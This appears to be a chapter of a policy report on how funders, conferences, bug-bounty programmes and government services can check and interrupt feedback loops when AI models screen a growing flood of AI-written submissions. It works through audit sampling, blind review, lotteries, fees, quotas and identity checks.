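The most direct way to check a model's decisions is to compare them with later outcomes. The maintainers of curl can often find out within days whether a reported flaw exists, but a funder waits years for outcomes and sees them only for the projects it funded.

Among those projects, even a sound score will look like a poor predictor of quality. In the original version of the drafting example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all submissions but only 0.38 among those that pass, because the passing submissions all have high scores. Baumann and colleagues cite a retrospective on the NeurIPS conference that found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations of accepted papers. A weak correlation among accepted cases therefore doesn't prove drift. A fall in their average quality from year to year would be better evidence.

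Such a fall is hard to detect when a funder supports few projects. Even if it could measure quality exactly, it would need to fund about 30 projects a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 1.24 to 0.68 between two years. ”la Caixa” funded 34 in 2025. When one submitter in ten redrafts, the drop is only to 1.16, and a funder would need well over 1,000 projects a year to detect it.

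The variety of the submissions that pass is quicker to measure. Baumann and colleagues found that their rewritten papers were 6.5 per cent more similar to one another than the originals. Li and colleagues found a narrower loss of variety. After five rounds of revision, 5 per cent of the human-written papers still scored below the AI reviewer's pass mark, though real reviewers had given them middling scores and a conference had accepted one. The low-scoring papers were disproportionately about subjects such as bias, risk and attacks on AI systems.

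An institution could check whether its sorting model is narrowing the range of submissions that pass by comparing their topics and styles with those of the whole intake. Looking only at the submissions that pass could mislead, because chatbots may be making all submissions more alike, whatever the model favours. But stable variety does not prove that the sorting still works. On Freelancer.com, cover letter scores became more spread out as they stopped predicting good work.

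Blind human ratings can be used to check the model without waiting for outcomes. People rate a sample of submissions, including rejected ones, without seeing the model's scores or knowing which texts a machine wrote. Comparing their ratings with the model's scores shows whether the model separates good submissions from bad ones as people do. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. Two older AI models that read only the text scored all three groups between 7.0 and 7.2. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found a similar weakness in Llama and Qwen models, while OpenAI's model reproduced about half the gap between human reviewers' scores for accepted and rejected papers.

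Good overall agreement can hide a specific blind spot. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) gave teams access to an AI assistant at different stages of a creative task. Human experts and a panel of ten language models scored the teams' proposals. The two panels' scores correlated at 0.61, and both panels rated teams with AI access above those without it.

But the experts also found the late-access proposals clearly less original and less suited to the task than the early-access ones. The language models' judgments showed no such difference, and leaving out the two models most closely related to the assistant changed almost nothing. Adding more AI judges would not have revealed the problem. An institution should therefore check agreement between experts and models separately for the kinds of submission it suspects have changed.

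A funder can also test its model with edited copies of old submissions. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dycke and Gurevych edited 133 accepted papers. They made 391 edits that broke the link between a paper's evidence and its claims, and 540 harmless edits for comparison. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of edit. A funder could make similar edits to past proposals, and have a current chatbot polish others without changing their content. If polishing changes the scores but breaking the evidence doesn't, the funder can tell, before any project outcomes are known, that its model is responding to style rather than substance.

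### Evidence from deployed systems

Published research covers the parts of the feedback loop much better than the whole. Wang and colleagues' survey draws on 230 publications and institutional records about AI in scholarly publishing. It finds good evidence that AI has increased the number of papers produced, that conferences use AI in reviewing at scale and that people can manipulate AI reviewers. It describes long-run feedback and the adaptation that follows a new policy as "less directly observed". Few studies follow a conference or journal as it introduces a defence, submitters respond and it adjusts the defence.

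Some field evidence suggests that people write for machine readers. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites research showing that companies revise their financial disclosures once they know machines read them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment that sent AI feedback on thousands of preprints to their authors. According to Wang and colleagues, this raised the share who revised within a month by 12.55 per cent relative to a control group. The experiment shows that AI feedback changes what authors do, but a higher revision rate does not mean the papers improved.

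On *AiraXiv* (2026), a publishing platform with AI reviewers, resubmitted manuscripts generally got higher AI scores than first versions. The platform's developers take this as a sign that authors refined their work. But the scores came from the same AI reviewers whose advice the authors followed, so they could also have risen because authors merely learned what those reviewers score highly.

Researchers have also connected several steps of the loop in experimental systems. Wang and colleagues describe SPARK, which learned from a large collection of conference reviews and then filtered new research ideas. Another system, Scientific Judge, learned from citation records and then supplied the score for training a model that proposes ideas. Language models did most of the evaluation of those ideas, so the work can't show whether the proposals moved toward or away from what scientists value.

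Institutions that use AI on real submissions have published only partial data. The AAAI conference gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for 2026, but the reviews contained no scores or recommendations. ”la Caixa” has published no independent scores for the proposals it rejected when it used AI on real submissions.

None of these public records both tracks a triage model through several retrainings on a growing share of machine-written submissions and compares each version with independent human judgments. An employer or email provider may have private data that would allow such a study.

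## Ways to interrupt the loop, and what they cost

Public records contain almost no independent judgments of the submissions that triage models reject. An institution can produce its own by picking some submissions at random, regardless of the model's score, and having reviewers assess them in full. This audit sample supplies labels for submissions that nobody would otherwise have judged.

### Audit samples and their arithmetic

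Suppose a funder's model flags 100 of 500 proposals. Reviewers read all 400 unflagged proposals and find 120 strong ones. They also read ten of the flagged proposals, chosen at random, and find one strong one. Each of these ten represents ten flagged proposals, so the funder counts it ten times and estimates that 130 of the 500 proposals, or 26 per cent, are strong. Without this weighting, the funder would get 121 out of 410, or 30 per cent.

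In general, a submission that had probability *p* of a full reading gets a weight of 1/*p*, both in such estimates and in training. The funder can vary *p*, for example by auditing half of the proposals just below the threshold and a twentieth of the rest, but *p* must be above zero for every proposal. The funder also has to drop its default labels, which would swamp the audited ones.

Unequal weights make the results less precise. A common way to approximate the effective number of labels is to divide the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 500²/(400 × 1² + 10 × 10²), or about 179, so the funder's 410 labels give about as much precision as 179 equally weighted ones.

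The harder problem is that ten audits reveal very little about rare mistakes. If a share *s* of flagged submissions are good, the chance of finding none in *n* audits is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The table shows the value of *s* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is commonly used as the upper limit on the true share when the audits find no good submissions.

| Audits, none of them good | True share of good ones could still be |
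|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

At ”la Caixa”, about 5 per cent of all applications won funding in 2025. If the foundation audited 59 proposals rejected by its screen and found none that deserved a grant, it could conclude only that the rejected proposals were probably no better than average, with at most 5 per cent deserving funding. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 299 audits, which is nearly four years of rejections at the 2025 rate of 76 a year. If the foundation wanted to know only about those 76 proposals, it would still have to audit 40 and find no winner to conclude that at most three deserved funding, and those audits would cancel more than half of the reading the screen saved.

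Large institutions don't have this difficulty. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, so 299 audits would cover one complaint in every 22,000.

A small funder can learn more from each audit by using reviewers' scores instead of counting winners. The average of ten scores is typically within a third of a standard deviation of the true average, which is close enough to show that the flagged proposals have become much better, but won't reveal a single outstanding one. Funders could also pool their audits. *Funding by Algorithm*, which came out of two years of work with 13 funders on three continents, has a section on cooperation and reuse between funders. But one funder's labels may be of little use to another with different criteria, and applicants submit their unpublished ideas in confidence.

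Most of the extra work falls on reviewers. Ten extra proposals would have added less than 2 per cent to the 638 that ”la Caixa” sent to review in 2025, so even a small funder can manage a small audit. However, a clean result would not prove that the screen is safe.

### Blind review

An audit label is independent only if the reviewer doesn't know what the model predicted. ”la Caixa” shows its reviewers the flags to spare them full assessments. An audit requires a full assessment anyway, so the funder can mix the audited proposals in with the others and leave them unmarked.

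Blind review can also help correct a model's old mistakes faster. The table applies the update rule from the theory of stable signals to a funder whose reviewers defer 90 per cent to any score they see. It assumes that blind reviewers judge quality correctly on average.

| Share of reviews done blind | Error multiplied each round by | Rounds until the error is below a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 22 |
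| 10% | 0.81 | 11 |
| 25% | 0.675 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 3 |

Hiding the score in one review in ten halves the wait. The calculation assumes unlimited data and that every kind of proposal is read at least once, so a real funder would do worse.

A funder can measure deference by showing the flag for a random half of the flagged proposals. Suppose reviewers agree with the model on 80 of 100 proposals when they see the flag and 65 of 100 when they don't. The flag seems to raise agreement by 15 percentage points, but with so few proposals the true effect could be from about 3 to 27. Reviewers who don't see the flag lose any useful information it contained, and they can still ask a chatbot of their own.

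### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the proposals that aren't good enough and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a draw for its Explorer Grants since 2013. The Volkswagen Foundation, the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy later adopted versions of the idea. The Swiss foundation uses its draw to choose between proposals that reviewers can't rank.

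In a survey of people who applied for Explorer Grants between 2013 and 2019, 63 per cent of the 126 respondents accepted random selection for that scheme and 25 per cent opposed it. Only 40 per cent accepted it for other kinds of grant. Past winners were more supportive than unsuccessful applicants, and most applicants said the draw hadn't changed how long they spent on their proposals. These results are evidence that applicants can tolerate a lottery, but they don't show whether it picks better science.

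If a lottery decides which eligible proposals get funded, the results of the funded projects are a fair guide to all the proposals in the draw. Applicants also gain nothing by raising a score beyond the one needed to enter. But they still gain by reaching that score, and proposals that fall short of it still produce no outcomes.

A funder that awards grants by lottery also has to limit entries, because AI makes it easy to write many proposals and each one adds a chance of winning. If 20 of 100 eligible proposals win, one entry has a 20 per cent chance, but someone who enters five eligible proposals has about a 67 per cent chance of at least one grant.

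### Archives, label records and fresh judgments

Independent labels are useful for retraining only if developers can later tell them apart from other labels. An institution can store with each label the model's version and score, whether the reviewer saw that score, and whether anyone read the full submission. At ”la Caixa”, an extra field showing which labels were assigned by default to screened-out proposals would let later developers drop those labels or audit some of the proposals.

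Storing these fields costs almost nothing, but an institution can't reconstruct them years later if it didn't keep them. Their accuracy also depends on reviewers' honesty, because an institution can't record chatbot use that reviewers hide, as some did at ICML.

An archive of submissions dated before ChatGPT's release gives an institution text that people almost certainly wrote. The institution can use it to measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, or to test how much chatbot editing changes its own model's scores. The archive is a poor training set, though. A model trained on Freelancer.com letters from 2021 would learn that a tailored letter predicts good work, which is no longer true. The archive also can't grow. The CaixaResearch Health call began in 2017, so it had at most six annual rounds before ChatGPT, and none of those proposals concerns a method invented since.

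Fresh human judgments keep up with such changes, but someone has to pay for them every year. If ”la Caixa” had promised independent labels for a tenth of its intake, it would have needed 49 in 2023 and 80 in 2026. A fixed number is easier to budget for, and the precision of an audit depends mainly on the number of labels. But how quickly retraining removes an error depends on the share of the intake that is labelled, which would fall from 10 to 6 per cent if the foundation stayed at 49 labels while its intake grew to 800. It could compensate by giving the fresh labels more weight, though this would add noise. And if the reviewers start to rely on chatbots, the "human" labels collected each year will gradually come to reflect the chatbots' judgments as well.

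### Evidence that is costly to fake

Better labels can't help much if the text no longer contains information about quality. A source in Narayanan's collection, part of a project on defending institutions against AI slop, says the tailored cover letter is now "a prerequisite rather than a differentiator". The blog post *ai is driving the cost of polish* argues that communities that used polish as an easy proxy for value must turn to provenance and verifiability, or lose the ability to select at all.

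*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models the choice economically. Senders can produce a written signal, which AI can improve by up to *L* units, and a "hard" signal, which is capped at *Q* units per sender. The receiver sees both signals but not how senders produced them. An AI company charges separate prices for membership and usage, which affect who uses AI and how cheaply a weak sender can imitate a strong one. In such a market, the written signal an institution relies on can weaken because a company in another industry cuts its prices.

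What counts as hard evidence depends on the field. For a bug report, it is a demonstration that makes the program fail, which curl's maintainers can run themselves. A programmer can submit working code with tests. A funder can hold interviews, as ”la Caixa” does. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, points out that AI has made checking easier too, but mostly where a machine can test a claim against something definite. Running a program can show whether it crashes, but there is no comparable test of whether the idea in a research proposal is good.

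Some checks on research papers are closer to the bug report. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) separates basic integrity checks, such as looking for fake citations or missing code and data, from "epistemic filters", such as requiring preregistration or a robustness check. Integrity checks are less controversial, because epistemic filters build in a disputed view of good science that software would then apply to every paper. The distinction also matters for a triage model because an author can satisfy a citation check only by citing real papers, but a chatbot can write a convincing paragraph about robustness in seconds.

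Saunders suggests that people may go back to trusting names and records where checking is too burdensome. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* similarly argues that publishing outlets that want only human writing will have to limit submissions to authors they trust not to use AI. Employers on Freelancer.com have already moved in that direction.

Selecting on track record puts newcomers at a disadvantage. In the signalling model's terms, their *Q* is close to zero, however able they are. It also creates another feedback loop, because people an institution turns away can't build the record it asks for next time. The institution could instead offer a short paid trial, or reserve some places for people without a record and judge them by interview. Both take staff time, and the same essay on detection mentions applicants who use AI to cheat in interviews.

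### Fees and submission limits

Fees and limits reduce the number of submissions before anyone has to score them. A fee works well only if the later selection can tell strong applicants from weak ones. Suppose a freelance job is worth $100 to the winner, and the client's short test gives strong applicants an 8 per cent chance and weak ones 2 per cent. Applying is then worth $8 to a strong applicant and $2 to a weak one, so a $5 fee deters only the weak. If the client can't tell them apart and everyone has a 3 per cent chance, the same fee deters both groups equally until the odds improve enough to justify paying it, and the client gets fewer applications of the same average quality.

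A refundable deposit deters people who send junk more than it deters careful reporters. If a software project returns a $50 deposit for every valid report, a careful reporter who is right 80 per cent of the time loses an average of $10 per report, while someone sending junk loses nearly the full $50. But the careful reporter needs $50 up front, and loses it whenever the project wrongly dismisses a real flaw.

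*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in high-stakes fields, rejects deposits partly because they disadvantage applicants with few resources. It accepts that a charge for each submission at least makes each extra one cost more money, which a subscription or flat fee doesn't. It also notes that after the European Patent Office began charging for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept their protection just as broad by giving up some of its depth.

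Limiting submissions avoids charging anyone. The blog post *Generative AI and the era of increased gatekeeping* lists several limits, including a cap of six applications per scientist per year at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and calls the trend a net loss to society. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) describes newer ones. *The Accounting Review* allows each author eight first-round submissions in 24 months, and ICLR has announced limits per author for 2027. Since 1 October 2026, the preprint repository arXiv has accepted at most two submissions a month from each submitter, in addition to an existing limit of three active submissions. The paper's main argument is that, besides cutting volume, a quota makes authors choose which manuscripts to send, and they know things about those manuscripts that the journal doesn't.

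The gain could be large. Suppose an author has five manuscripts whose quality follows a bell curve, and may send two. If the author ranks them perfectly, the two will on average be 0.83 standard deviations better than the five. If the author's judgment has a correlation of only 0.5 with quality, the gain falls to about 0.41. Authors are overconfident. In a survey that the paper cites, authors at a large computer science conference typically gave their papers a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, when about 25 per cent got in. A quota can still work, because authors can rank their papers correctly even if they overestimate all of them.

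Quotas don't prevent several kinds of flooding. The NIH cap affects only people who would otherwise send more than six applications, so it does nothing if the growth comes from many people sending one each. An applicant allowed one submission can still write 20 drafts and send the one that scores best. In 34 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, requests became longer or more complex but not more numerous, which a cap on numbers wouldn't limit.

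Ellis reports that bug bounty programmes have most often responded to the surge by restricting AI-assisted reports, restricting researchers with a low reputation, or accepting one report at a time. He accepts these as temporary measures but considers them the wrong long-term answer, because a real vulnerability is a risk whoever found it. A programme that wrongly dismisses a report misses the bug and perhaps loses the researcher's willingness to report again, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it. The one-at-a-time rule is also hardest on the most productive people. If a project needed a week to close each report, curl's batch of 45 findings would have taken most of a year. Ellis would rather see researchers get better education and tools before they submit, though that wouldn't stop someone who doesn't care whether a report is valid.

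### Identity checks

A limit per person works only if the institution knows who each person is. The curl project found that reporters it had banned could open new accounts. Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity into the services most exposed to flooding, since software could then enforce a limit for each claimant. The same system could fill in facts the government already holds, which would make honest applications easier. More than 100 jurisdictions have digital identity systems, though these vary greatly in quality.

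Identity checks can restrict submissions to qualified people, but *Flow-by-Flow* notes that this doesn't limit how much those people can produce with AI. Someone penalised by one institution can also move to another. To prevent that, institutions would have to share records of identities and penalties, which the paper rejects as surveillance infrastructure. People without documents would have trouble using such a system, and so might anyone with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting a flaw in their employer's product.

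### Who loses access

Governments have already tried most of these measures. Schmitz and colleagues sort the possible responses into four groups and count how often governments had used three of them against a suspected flood of submissions.

| Response | Cases, out of 84 | Speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add friction, such as fees, caps or in-person appointments | 14 | Fast | Deters people with valid claims |
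| Reduce the benefit, such as narrower eligibility or fines for failed applications | Not counted | Needs legislation | Conflicts with the service's purpose |
| Redesign the service | 13 | Years, for large changes | High initial cost |
| Use AI in processing | 21 | Piecemeal so far | Legal limits, bias and dependence on suppliers |

Governments have used or considered several kinds of friction. Japanese authorities blocked certain internet addresses from submitting to a public consultation. A Dutch reform stopped intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain requests. Australia considered reintroducing fees for freedom of information requests. Schmitz and colleagues write that the responses so far appear effective, but they didn't measure this and base their confidence mostly on earlier surges in demand.

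The case against friction is that it most deters people who are poorer, less digitally skilled or otherwise vulnerable, whether or not their claims are valid. Many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications for this or similar reasons. Friction may also do little to stop a determined adversary, and some forms stop working, as CAPTCHAs did once software could solve them. Chatbots give ordinary people help that others already had. According to the essay on the detection arms race, there is no problem with job seekers polishing their letters with AI, because the wealthy have long had people to do it for them.

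Friction can shut people out, but so can a backlog. *Drowning in slop* (Freedman, 2026) cites a 39 per cent rise in claims to British employment tribunals in the year to March 2026, with some hearings now listed for 2029. Language models may not be the only cause. If claims rose by that much and stayed there, a tribunal that had been keeping pace would add 14 months' work to its backlog in three years, assuming its capacity didn't change. An unfairly dismissed worker who needs the money soon may give up or accept a poor settlement. To keep pace through friction alone, the tribunal would have to deter 28 per cent of claimants, and they would not necessarily be the ones with the weakest claims.

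Freedman takes both problems seriously, and warns that governments may panic and suppress demand so severely that they hurt those who most need help. A tribunal can count the people in its queue but not those who never file, because they leave no record, much like the proposals that a funder rejects unread. Friction will therefore tend to look better in official statistics than it is. An institution that introduces a fee or a cap could check for this harm by surveying eligible people who didn't apply.

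### Services that need less free text

Schmitz and colleagues would prefer governments to redesign services before a flood of AI-written submissions arrives. Structured forms would replace open letters, fixed rules would handle routine cases, and people would receive some benefits without applying. If a tax office already has a record of someone's income, that person doesn't need to write persuasively about it, and there is no text for a chatbot to improve. The redesign removes the features that are easiest to change instead of trying to learn which ones are still informative.

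Little redesign has happened so far, and all 13 examples in the dataset were small, such as a service in South Korea for checking whether case numbers are genuine. Larger changes need upfront funding, cooperation between agencies and often new laws, and can take decades. They may also increase demand. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 per cent. That increase is a success if the reports describe real problems, but the city still needs the staff and money to fix them.

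A form also limits what people can explain. Someone whose case doesn't fit the boxes, perhaps because the official record is wrong, needs a way to explain it in their own words, but other people will use chatbots to write these explanations. A bug report can rely on a runnable test and a short description. Research funders have fewer options because they can't look up whether an experiment is worth doing.
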